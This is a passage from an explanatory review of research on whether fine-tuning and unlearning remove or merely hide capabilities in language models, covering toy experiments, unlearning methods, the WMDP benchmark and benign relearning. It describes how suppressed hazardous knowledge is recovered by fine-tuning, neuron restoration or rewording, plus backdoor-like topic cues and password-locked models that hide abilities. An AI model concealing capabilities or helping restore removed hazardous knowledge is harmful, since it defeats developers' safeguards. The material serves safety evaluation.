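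This also means that developers can speed up or slow down the loss without changing the suppression. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pulls a model away from its pretrained state over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, for example, that is 100,000 steps. When weight decay took fewer steps than drift alone would have, the model lost the representations sooner. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed the loss, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. Neither technique changed how quickly the behaviour disappeared. If the same holds for larger models, a developer who keeps a model close to its original weights to protect its useful skills will also protect whatever the training suppressed.

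Luo and colleagues also retrained the model on the full grammar from various points in its fine-tuning. From points between suppression and loss, it relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a model starting from random weights learned them. From the latest starting point, only the top rule still came back faster. But relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules ever less likely and retraining had to undo this. A suppressed ability can therefore take more training to recover even while the representations behind it are intact. These relearning figures come from a single model.

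### A small model that lost its French

The researchers then tried something closer to ordinary language. They trained a model with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before the 100th fine-tuning step.

To check whether the model retained its ability in French, the researchers compared its representations of real French sentences with those of the same sentences with most of the words shuffled. The two should differ if the ability remains. The representations became much more alike only after about 100 steps. The results were similar when the researchers removed English instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish, which has a very different sentence structure.

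They also retrained the fine-tuned model on bilingual text, alongside a comparison model that had never seen French. The fine-tuned model recovered its French almost immediately if it had earlier had only 100 steps of English-only training. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much bilingual training as the comparison model, so its French was close to erased, judged by the training needed to relearn it.

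That happened quickly, since 1,000 steps amounted to only 1% as much text as pretraining, which lasted 100,000 steps with batches of the same size. Weight decay is very unlikely to be the cause, because at the settings used it would take well over 100,000 steps to have its full effect, and runs without it showed the same trend. The experiment also had only one fine-tuning run for each direction, in a model thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning only ever makes superficial changes. Suppression and loss were orders of magnitude apart in the artificial grammar, but much closer with French.

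### Features that share the same space

In the cases so far, the machinery behind a behaviour has either survived or decayed as a whole. But in a real network, many abilities share the same units, so removing one ability can damage another. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies how suppression works when abilities share units, in a network so small that every contribution could be traced.

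Their model is an autoencoder. Its input is a list of 16 numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, and most of them are zero at any time. An encoder compresses the list into four numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct all 16 from those four. Four dimensions are too few to give each feature its own, so the features have to overlap. The researchers placed two features, A and B, on the same line, with A pushing the internal state one way along it and B pushing it the other, so deleting the line would remove both.

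They then trained the model to stop reporting B while still reconstructing the other 15 features, at first leaving the encoder fixed. The decoder computes B's output as

output = max(0, s + b)

where s is a score based on the four internal numbers and b is a constant called the bias. After suppression, s + b was almost always below zero, so the output was silent. But in all 100 models with this arrangement, the presence of B still raised the score. The signal was there, and the cut-off at zero hid it.

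Samanta and colleagues tried to recover it by resetting one of the model's 144 parameters, the bias, to its value before the suppression. They measured the result with AUROC, a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input with B gets a higher output than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two inputs with B score 0.6 and 0.3, and two without it score 0.4 and 0.1. The input with B scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give higher scores to inputs without B.

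Restoring the bias raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. In the 30 models with a reported figure from before suppression, it had been 0.853, so the output regained most of its ability to distinguish inputs that contained B from those that didn't. The repaired output was still limited as a detector, catching 35.5% of the inputs that contained B when the threshold was set to allow about 1% false alarms.

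They also tried a cruder repair, which dropped the minus sign from negative values instead of cutting them off at zero. This reactivated the silent output, but for the wrong inputs. Suppose the bias is −1, B alone adds 0.5 to the score, and A alone subtracts 0.5. The totals are −0.5 for B and −1.5 for A. Without the minus signs they become 0.5 and 1.5, so A activates the B detector three times as strongly as B does.

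| State of the model | AUROC for B | Error when B is present | Error when B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.001 |
| Minus signs dropped | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.912 |

The two repairs look almost equally good on inputs that contain B. The difference shows up only in negative controls, which here are inputs without B. Any claim to have recovered a suppressed ability needs the same kind of test. If a model starts producing French again after an intervention, for instance, researchers need to check whether it does so when French is appropriate or has become more likely to produce French words everywhere.

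Output size alone can also mislead in the other direction. In a version of the model with a smoother output function, suppression shrank the typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851. Anyone who amplified the near-zero output could have read B from it as well as before.

### When the shared space changes

Restoring the bias worked because the encoder was fixed, so B still reached the internal state at full strength. When the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder during suppression, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, compared with 0.820 for matching models with a fixed encoder. The encoder now passed B on at a strength of 0.0023, down from 0.2, and the AUROC of a linear probe on the internal state had fallen from 0.867 to 0.511.

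The penalty on B's output seems to account for little of B's weakening in the encoder. To test its effect, Samanta and colleagues started with models that had learned to suppress B while the encoder was fixed, then let the encoder train on different parts of the task. Training only B's own output, penalty included, reduced B's strength from 0.2 to 0.176. Training only the other 15 outputs reduced it to 0.0025.

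B shared space in the internal state with the other features but was unrelated to them, so it interfered with their reconstruction without helping to predict them. Shrinking B made their reconstruction more accurate, and their average error fell by a third. When the researchers repeated this training with B set to zero in every input, B could not interfere with the other features, and its encoding did not change.

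Even then, B was not completely gone. A more flexible probe, which combined many small decision trees, still detected it with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. The remaining trace was faint, since adding a little random noise to the internal state lowered the AUROC to 0.502, which is about chance. A failed repair or a failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that training has removed something.

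The fixed encoder also makes the repair look more effective than it would otherwise. In models with an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. Every repair also relied on a saved copy of the old bias, so the technique can be used to study suppression but is not a general method of attack.

### Where suppression ends and loss begins

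Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of machinery to random drift, while Samanta and colleagues attribute it to systematic pressure from everything else the model is learning. The difference probably comes from the data. The artificial grammar's deleted rules never appeared during fine-tuning, so they could not interfere with other learning, whereas B kept appearing in the autoencoder's inputs and interfering. Setting B to zero made the autoencoder's data more like the grammar's, and the pressure on B disappeared.

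On this reading, suppression stays shallow when the training is short, moves the weights in small steps, stays close to the original model or changes only the last stages of the computation. The capability is lost when drift or weight decay has enough time to act, or when the training can change the earlier layers and the suppressed material keeps interfering with tasks the model still has to do. In both studies, training harder against the behaviour itself contributed little to this loss once the behaviour had gone.

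In language models, dangerous knowledge is often correlated with harmless knowledge, a case neither experiment covers. B was independent of the features around it, so weakening it did not hurt the autoencoder's performance. Samanta and colleagues point out that if B had been correlated with those features, the training could have rewarded keeping part of it. A language model that should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent still needs most of the relevant chemistry to answer questions about pesticides, so continued training on harmless chemistry may preserve that knowledge.

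Evidence from models much larger than toy models also supports the general pattern that behaviour changes first and the mechanisms behind the old behaviour last longer. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) studied six pairs of original and fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They found that the later layers of the fine-tuned model could still process the original model's internal states and would return to its behaviour. The depths at which this happened varied with the model and the behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi caution that this does not show where the fine-tuning made its changes.

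The evidence for the numerical laws is weaker. Luo and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate only in the artificial grammar. When they fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to use a single code formatting style, suppression and loss separated only in some cases. All their experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on examples, so they do not cover reinforcement learning, which is a large part of post-training in current models. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder does not show that unlearning works the same way in a language model.

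If the law for drift carries over, models should usually lose abilities more slowly in real fine-tuning than in these experiments. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their grammar model at the same learning rate as in pretraining. Jain and colleagues say that fine-tuning usually uses a rate 10 to 1,000 times lower, which would make the loss of abilities 100 to 1 million times slower. That would help explain why suppressed abilities are so often recoverable in large models. In the main experiments of *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), for example, language models regained their performance after retraining on as little as a tenth of the material they were supposed to have forgotten.

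## What unlearned models still contain

Unlearning is the attempt to train knowledge out of a finished model. A developer may try it because someone has asked for their private data to be deleted, because of a lawsuit over copyrighted books, or because the model contains too much information about weapons. Researchers traced every mechanism in the small networks above, but nobody can do that in a large language model, so researchers first had to define successful unlearning and then find indirect ways to test for it.

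### The strict standard

Machine unlearning originally meant removing the influence of part of a model's training data. If a model was trained on a dataset D, the part to remove is the forget set F, and the rest is the retain set R. A developer could train a new model on R alone, but unlearning aims for the same result with much less compute by adjusting the existing model.

Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so the same data can produce many different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if

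distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(R)

Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for a large model, and most research allows some gap. One common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires that, for every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

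and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier for one than for the other.

Few of the methods called unlearning in language models come with any such guarantee. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers should keep the word for methods judged against a retrained model, and should call the others suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, depending on what they do. Part of the reason is that many requests to forget do not specify any data. If a developer wants a model to forget how to make bombs, someone has to decide how much ordinary chemistry it should forget too, which is a policy decision.

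The other part concerns abilities that a model built from the data without memorising it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's worked maths solutions without permission. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at maths from having trained on it. The strict definition requires removing that improvement too, unless a model trained without those solutions would also have it.

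The strict definition can also be weaker than a safety team wants. If a dangerous fact appears in both F and R, a model retrained on R may still give the answer, and so should a correctly unlearned one. Yoon and colleagues accept this, since their definition concerns the influence of data and doesn't guarantee what a model will say. For dangerous capabilities, the more useful standard is how much training a model needs to relearn the capability, compared with a model that never had it. A model that met the strict definition exactly would need as much training on the removed material as the model trained without it, but that could still be very little.

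Approximate versions leave another gap. Researchers can measure the distance between two models by their behaviour on a chosen set of prompts, so a model whose knowledge is only suppressed could come close to the retrained one on those prompts and differ from it everywhere else. Yoon and colleagues therefore also want tests that try to recover the forgotten material from both models. Critics reply that nobody can afford to retrain a leading model just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues suggest that developers use a substitute and state what it is, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the developer added F. They say a developer with neither should claim only that the model no longer discloses the material.

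### How the methods work

Most methods use two collections of text, one on the unwanted topic and one of material that the model should go on handling well. Call the model's average loss on them L_forget and L_retain, where loss is its surprise at each next token. Ordinary training reduces loss. Gradient difference, a very common method, increases it on the forget set and reduces it on the retain set by minimising

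L = α × L_retain − L_forget

where α sets how much the retain set counts. Without the retain term, the method is plain gradient ascent.

The subtracted loss has no upper limit. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.001 the loss is 6.9, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore always lower L by making the model even worse on the forget set, and the damage can spread beyond that set. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small project from a course run by BlueDot Impact, examined six public versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method for removing hazardous biology. The gradient-difference version scored 24.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, so it did no better than guessing on subjects the unlearning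 was not meant to remove.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, limits this problem by easing off as it succeeds. It derives from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses only rejected ones, which here are the forget set. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

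L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. At the start r is 1, and the push away from the text is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, the push is only about 2% as strong once the text has become a hundredth as likely. Developers usually add a retain term here too. The gentler formula did not save the NPO version in the BlueDot project, which wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt.

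A different approach, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), acts on the model's internal representations. On forget-set text, it trains a few layers to produce an arbitrary pattern, and on other text it holds them close to what they produced before:

L = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on forget text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text

Here h is the representation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's representation of the same text, u is a random direction and c sets how far to push h in that direction. When the model gets a hazardous question, its later layers receive something close to noise. The RMU version in the BlueDot project still scored 62.5% on MMLU, so it had kept far more of its general knowledge.

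Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression and RMU as obfuscation. They also discuss methods that edit particular facts, methods that train the model to reply "I don't know", and filters around a model with unchanged weights. None of the three formulas above contains the retrained model, so training does not push the unlearned model towards it. A model that had never been trained on the forget set would presumably answer a virology question using the other biology it had learned, rather than turn the question into noise.

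### The question set that most studies use

Most safety research on unlearning reports results on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and the rest chemistry. The questions test background knowledge as a proxy for the ability to cause harm, and the benchmark includes collections of text for models to forget and to retain. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers 73.2% of the biology questions correctly. Researchers usually consider a method successful if it lowers the score to near 25%, the level expected from guessing, without much reducing scores on general tests such as MMLU. The unlearning method RMU lowered the biology score to 28%.

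But 25% is an odd target, because a model trained without the hazardous texts would still know a good deal of ordinary biology and could use it to rule out some of the wrong options. Suppose such a model would score 45% (an invented figure, since nobody has trained one). An unlearned model scoring 25% would then be doing worse than ignorance of the hazardous texts would explain. A score far below 25% would be stranger still, because a model has to recognise right answers to avoid them that consistently.

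Yoon and colleagues argue that WMDP measures suppression, because it doesn't specify which training data to delete and offers no retrained model for comparison. They contrast it with TOFU, a benchmark that does include a retrained model. TOFU compares the probability each model assigns to the correct answer relative to wrong ones, then applies a statistical test to see whether the unlearned and retrained models differ. Several later studies used TOFU's questions without the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. Yoon and colleagues worry that this rewards the wrong methods, because a method designed to block answers will always do well on a test that only counts missing answers.

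### Testing on facts that the attacker never had

One way to check whether knowledge is still in a model is to retrain the model on the topic and see how fast it improves, but the retraining may teach it the facts anew. In October 2024, Deeb and Roger published a test that avoids this problem. They simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model on some of the facts that a method was supposed to have removed, then measured the model's accuracy on different facts that cannot be inferred from the first group.

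Deeb and Roger trained a model on one dataset of randomly generated people with random birth years, then applied an unlearning method to all of them. Because the years are random, relearning one person's birth year reveals nothing about anyone else's. Fine-tuning on half of the people can get the model to attempt this kind of question and answer in the right format, but if the other half of the years are gone, it can only guess them. Any accuracy above chance on that half must come from information that remained in the weights after unlearning.

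Real-world facts are harder to separate, and the other three datasets dealt with that in different ways. One asked for the years of major events. For MMLU, the researchers kept each subject on one side of the split. They removed WMDP questions that tested a skill or relied on the same fact as another question, so that the training questions could not give away the test questions. Roger (2024) explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that the unlearning mostly used ordinary text containing the facts, since a real developer would not have the exam questions to train on.

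They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on statements of the wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the accessible facts restored accuracy on the held-out facts to 88% of its level before unlearning. No method came close to halving that accuracy on any of the four datasets, even when they made the unlearning strong enough to start ruining the model. Roger concluded that these methods were much more like training a model to refuse than removing information.

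The 88% is a share of the original accuracy, which includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. In a hypothetical case where a model answered 70% of four-option questions correctly before unlearning, 88% of that accuracy would be 61.6%. If we subtract from both figures the 25% that guessing would give, the model has about 81% of its original advantage over guessing. Even that lower figure is far too high to support the claim that the knowledge had gone.

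This design also avoids the need for a comparison model, the lack of which makes acquisition cost hard to measure in commercial systems. With independent facts, an evaluator knows in advance how a model that never learned them would do, because it would have to guess. This works less well for the real-world sets, because practice on one subject could make a model better at multiple-choice questions in general, and a sense of when things tend to happen helps with the dates of events. The random birthdays have neither problem, but the model learned them in a late round of fine-tuning, which may store facts differently from pretraining. The result held for both kinds of data, so the weaknesses of one kind alone cannot explain it.

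A reader of Roger's post raised a subtler objection. Suppose someone removed everything a model knew about Harry Potter. The model's remaining knowledge might hint at the missing facts so strongly that a little Potter-related training would let it reconstruct them, and the test would then wrongly count them as knowledge the model had kept. Roger doubted that this would be much comfort, because people trying to misuse the model could recover the facts the same way. The objection does not apply to random birth years, which a model cannot work out from what it still knows.

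The test can also pass a model that still holds the hazardous knowledge, because it relies on fine-tuning to bring out whatever a model knows. Roger gave the hypothetical example of a model that recalls the material only when a prompt contains a password, and that also resists fine-tuning. Roger did not think that anyone could make a model resist fine-tuning that well, and expected any such resistance to fail against an attacker with full access and decent resources. The test is also designed for facts rather than skills. The researchers removed skill-based questions from WMDP because practising a skill on some problems improves it on others. Roger suggested that the approach might extend to skills that depend on specific knowledge, such as the syntax of a programming language.

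### Two ways of hiding an answer

Two years later, researchers looked inside unlearned models for the facts themselves. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took public models that had been through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material and compared their neurons with those of the original models. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research scheme at the AI company Anthropic, and published it on 23 November 2026. Their unit of study was a neuron that adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running internal state, multiplied by how active the neuron is:

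contribution of neuron i = aᵢ(x) × wᵢ

The activity aᵢ depends on the input x, while wᵢ is the same for every input. With both, the researchers could study what activates a neuron and which words it makes more likely.

They also scored the models using a method that does not depend on picking a letter. For example, a harmless question might ask which port secure web traffic normally uses, with 21, 25, 80 and 443 as the options. The standard test shows the model all four with letters attached and records which letter it picks. The alternative drops the letters and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. If unlearning has only disturbed the model's choice of letter, "443" can still score highest.

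According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), Shone and Dunlap's study covered 23 unlearned models, some of which scored close to 25% on the standard test. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap themselves conclude that most of the methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge but leave it in place.

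They found two mechanisms. One resembles a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular cue sets off. Here the cue is the topic. When the model reads text about cybersecurity, a shift in its internal state scrambles the computation that follows, but it processes other text normally. This is the reverse of the password-locked models that Greenblatt and Roger built, in which a cue switched an ability on. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test worked this way, which fits Yoon and colleagues' complaint about benchmarks. Developers who choose methods by their WMDP scores will tend to choose ones that make the model respond to a cue in this way.

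The other mechanism blocks the answer near the output. According to 凤凰网, gradient ascent, NPO, a variant called SimNPO, and TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, all work this way. The answer appears to form about halfway through the model's layers, as it did before unlearning, and then disappears shortly before the end. Neurons that were already active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times with TAR, and presumably drowned out the answer. This resembles the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in the later layers of their letter-counting models.

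The researchers then tried to undo the changes. In several of the models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. In models made with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the internal state in one overall direction whenever the input concerned cybersecurity. When the researchers cancelled this shift, the correct answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%.

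The repair probably didn't put the knowledge back, even though the restored neurons came from a model that still had it. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273, according to 凤凰网. A few dozen restored neurons are therefore unlikely to have held the answers to a whole range of questions. Cancelling a single direction is even less likely to have added knowledge, because it only removes something from the model.

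The ranking of full answers is weaker evidence on its own. A capable model that had never read the cybersecurity texts would also rank some correct answers first, because it could work them out or because they sound more plausible than the alternatives. Without such a model for comparison, nobody can tell how many of the surviving answers show retained knowledge. The case that unlearning hides knowledge rests more on the repairs, and on how well they agree with Deeb and Roger's results, which came from a very different kind of test.

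The companion study also suggests how a model behaves when it really cannot recall a fact. After the researchers disabled the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez, a sensible guess for someone who remembers only that the author was a famous Latin American. The study also found a neuron that promoted the word "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Deleting everything that helps a model recall a hacking tool could therefore damage its knowledge of the Bible, which helps explain why training so readily switches off access to knowledge instead of removing it.

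### Where removal looks more real

Some knowledge may have been erased rather than hidden. Nine of the 23 models ranked the correct answer first on no more than half of the questions they had once got right, and the other 14 had also lost some answers. But a poor ranking doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Most of the K-FADE and CUT models' answers came back, even though these models started below 50%, which would put them among the nine if the two sets of figures cover the same questions.

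The best candidate in the BlueDot project was IDK-AP, one of the methods that train models to say "I don't know". The project applied the same kind of internal repair to several of its models and measured how much of the lost WMDP biology score returned. The models unlearned with RMU, NPO and a variant of RMU regained between 57% and 64% of the lost score. The IDK-AP model regained 19%, and it also regained little when the project fine-tuned it on unrelated maths problems.

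The repair may have failed on the IDK-AP model simply because unlearning had damaged the model generally, leaving less to recover on any topic. The model scored 47.3% on MMLU, whereas the least damaged of the six scored 65.3%, so it had lost a lot of knowledge that had nothing to do with weapons. The failure of one repair is also weak evidence that the next will fail. Samanta and colleagues, for example, found that a more flexible probe detected a feature that a simple probe had missed.

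The same project gives a better reason to think that some of the loss is real. It sampled cases where a repair changed a model's wrong answer into a right one, and the model's written reasoning supported the answer in only 40% to 47% of them. In most of the others the model contradicted itself or wrote nonsense, and in the rest it chose the right option without any supporting reasoning. The samples were small, and nobody seems to have independently checked the judgments. Still, somebody who wants help with a dangerous experiment needs a coherent explanation, and a model can regain its test score well before it can give one.

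The project's control was the set of answers that were right both before and after the repair. The reasoning behind them was sound only 60% to 63% of the time. By comparison, the original model contradicted itself in about 7% of cases. So a good part of the incoherence came from the unlearning and predated the repair. A test that counts only correct choices can't show whether more training would restore coherent explanations as well.

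Some researchers are more hopeful about methods with a narrower target. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and clamped, or held down, the features linked to harmful questions. They report that this reduced harmful answers and largely spared harmless ones. Clamping may be a very good barrier, but if it happens while the model is running, the capability stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the clamp.

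### What a barrier is worth

A barrier may be all that a developer needs. Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often a sufficient goal, as long as the developer claims nothing more. If a model runs only on a company's own servers and customers can't fine-tune it, a person with a dangerous question can do little except reword it. Even so, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which reworded questions brought back information that had seemed forgotten.

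The value of the barrier then depends on what else protects the model. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, an essay by a researcher who has worked on making unlearning last by training a second model on the first one's outputs, treats safety as several layers of defence that together push the average risk towards zero. Layers help most when they fail independently. If unlearning and a refusal mechanism each block nine in ten dangerous requests, and their failures are independent, only one request in a hundred gets past both. The second layer adds no protection against a trick that defeats both.

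The BlueDot project found evidence that unlearning can add a layer of protection or remove one. In the model made with the RMU variant, the project switched off refusals, which fell from 98% of harmful requests to none. The WMDP biology score did not recover, and the margin of error ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Unlearning was therefore a second layer of protection in that model, independent of refusals. In the IDK-AP model, unlearning itself cut refusals from 98% of harmful requests to 0%. The developer had made the model worse at hazardous biology but had also removed its protection against every other kind of harmful request, which a WMDP score would not have revealed.

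With open-weight models, however, the people a developer most wants to stop can change the weights themselves. The attacker in Deeb and Roger's study needed some of the forgotten facts and the ability to fine-tune the model, and many people have both. The protection therefore lasts only if unlearning removed the knowledge rather than hiding it.

Even complete removal would have limits. Roger points out that a model can relearn a missing fact from a document in the prompt, or work it out if it is capable enough, and that removal cannot separate good uses of knowledge from bad ones. The knowledge a model uses to help students with security exercises would also help a criminal. Roger expected removal to be most useful for information that is very hard to rediscover, with virology as a leading example, and to become less useful as models get better at working things out.

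## How further training brings suppressed capabilities back

Anyone who fine-tunes a model may bring back a capability its developer suppressed, even unintentionally. How much comes back depends on how the new training data relate to the suppressed material. Someone who wants the capability back can train on that material itself, while a customer might train on similar material or on harmless, unrelated data. Unrelated data matter most for release decisions, because developers and customers routinely fine-tune models that have already passed their safety tests.

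### Training on the suppressed material

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measured how quickly an unlearned model recovers when it is retrained on data about the same subject. Qwen3-8B originally answered 64.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered its score to 38.9%. After 25 steps of retraining, the model scored 61.0%, regaining 85% of what it had lost.

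They also tested their own unlearning method, LOCUS. It first swaps internal activity between matched hazardous and harmless questions to find the parts of the model that most affect its answers to the hazardous ones. In those parts, it weakens the directions that separate the two kinds of question, sparing directions that other abilities use. It then trains about 1% of the parameters there to suppress whatever is left. The table gives the biology scores during retraining, in per cent.

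| Steps of retraining | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | Representation-based method | LOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 | 40.7 | 42.3 | 37.8 |
| 10 | 52.4 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 40.1 |
| 25 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 55.6 | 44.5 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| 100 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 58.4 |

The gradient-ascent and LOCUS models started with scores about one point apart, but the LOCUS model took more than 50 steps to reach the score that the gradient-ascent model reached in 10. A test given just after unlearning would have missed this difference. Two smaller models, from Google's Gemma family and Microsoft's Phi family, showed the same pattern.

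With the three older methods, the scores level off just below the original 64.8%. Models learning biology from scratch would have no particular reason to stop there, so retraining probably restored knowledge they already had. The LOCUS model recovered more slowly, and its score was still climbing at step 100. It is unclear how much of this slower recovery reflects real erasure, because Das and Roy did not retrain a comparable model that had never learned the material. They claim only that LOCUS makes recovery harder.

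In the middle layers of the LOCUS model, a simple probe found the right answer about 31.5% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With the older methods, its accuracy was 67% to 68%. But 100 steps of training restored about three-quarters of the LOCUS model's lost score, so here too the probe's failure was weak evidence that the capability had been erased.

### Training on related material

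Forgotten content can also come back when the new training data do not contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, after which it reproduced the passage.

The obvious explanation is that the two texts share a topic. BLUR, a benchmark that Hu and other colleagues released in 2025, tested this by sorting retraining texts into three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, the most relevant text described Harry, the next covered wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was "Lorem ipsum" filler. More relevant text brought back more of the forgotten answers.

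Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that shared sentence form matters more than shared topic. (This is not the paper on the term "unlearning" discussed earlier.) They found two problems with BLUR's comparison. Its three sets of text differed in size, and each model went through its set once, so models with larger sets received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so measuring only at the end could mean comparing one model at its peak with another in a dip.

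Most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared in repeat experiments that used the same number of steps for every set and took the best score from each run. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original model's wording an answer repeats in the same order. For the Harry Potter questions, the filler worked about as well as the descriptions of Harry. But a model damaged by unlearning could gain ROUGE-L points just by writing fluent sentences again, so these results are weaker evidence about knowledge than they seem.

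### Separating topic from sentence form

A cleaner test used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Yoon and colleagues took a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights that had learned about all 200 authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tried to restore its knowledge of those ten authors' full names. The questions about names followed much the same pattern, giving an author's birthplace and usually a date of birth, and asking for the full name.

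One retraining set kept the topic and changed the form, asking about other details of the same authors' lives, such as their awards. The other kept the form and changed the topic, asking for the full names of authors the model had not unlearned. To check that the sets differed as intended, the researchers measured how closely their wording matched the forgotten questions and answers:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

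An edit adds, removes or replaces one character. Turning "kitten" into "sitting" takes three edits, and the longer word has seven letters, so their similarity is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. The same-form set averaged 0.45 and the same-topic set 0.23.

In one comparison, training on the same-form set brought back 20% of the names after 11 steps and 80% after 23. Training on the same-topic set brought back none after 47 steps, even though its questions contained the names. The percentages are rough because there were only about ten names to recover, but the difference is large.

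The researchers also ran both kinds of retraining on a control model that had never trained on the ten authors, and it produced none of the names. The names that came back must therefore have survived in the unlearned model's weights. Das and Roy had no such control, so they could not draw this conclusion.

To explain the result, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, which is the name itself. They then compared the model's average loss on the two parts:

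loss ratio = loss on template words / loss on keywords

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was mostly becoming less likely to write the template. When the researchers supplied the template, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Retraining on similar sentences makes the template likely again, and the model then fills in the name. Much as with the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, training had left the knowledge intact but kept it from reaching the output.

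This explanation also suggests a remedy. Before unlearning, the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the questions about names in many different ways, so that the model could not succeed by avoiding a single sentence pattern. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, retraining on questions in the original pattern brought back no names. It is unclear whether retraining on questions in the new wordings would have brought any back.

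### How far the result extends

The evidence from real knowledge is less clear. In another Harry Potter test, training on text that fully or partly answered five of the ten questions barely helped the model recover. Training on trivia about characters such as Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes helped a lot, sometimes raising scores above their level before unlearning. Recovered knowledge alone cannot explain scores that high. The model had only been pretrained, so some of the gain probably came from practice at answering questions.

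In a biology test, the supposedly off-topic text kept some technical terms from the text it imitated, so topic and form were not fully separate. Yoon and colleagues also suggest that sentence form explains BLUR's original results. But in two of BLUR's three benchmarks, the retraining sets rank in the same order by topic and by form. In the third, the sets' similarity scores differ by little more than 0.01. Deeb and Roger's experiments can't separate the effects of topic and form either, because the facts they used for retraining often shared both a format and a subject area with the facts they held back.

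Sentence form can therefore matter more than topic when the forgotten facts all follow one pattern. Nobody has shown that the same is true of knowledge spread across textbooks, research papers and online discussions. If it is, companies that let customers fine-tune their models could not rely on searching uploaded data for a forbidden topic, because the search would miss data that share only the sentence form. Rejecting everything with a similar form would block many harmless customers.

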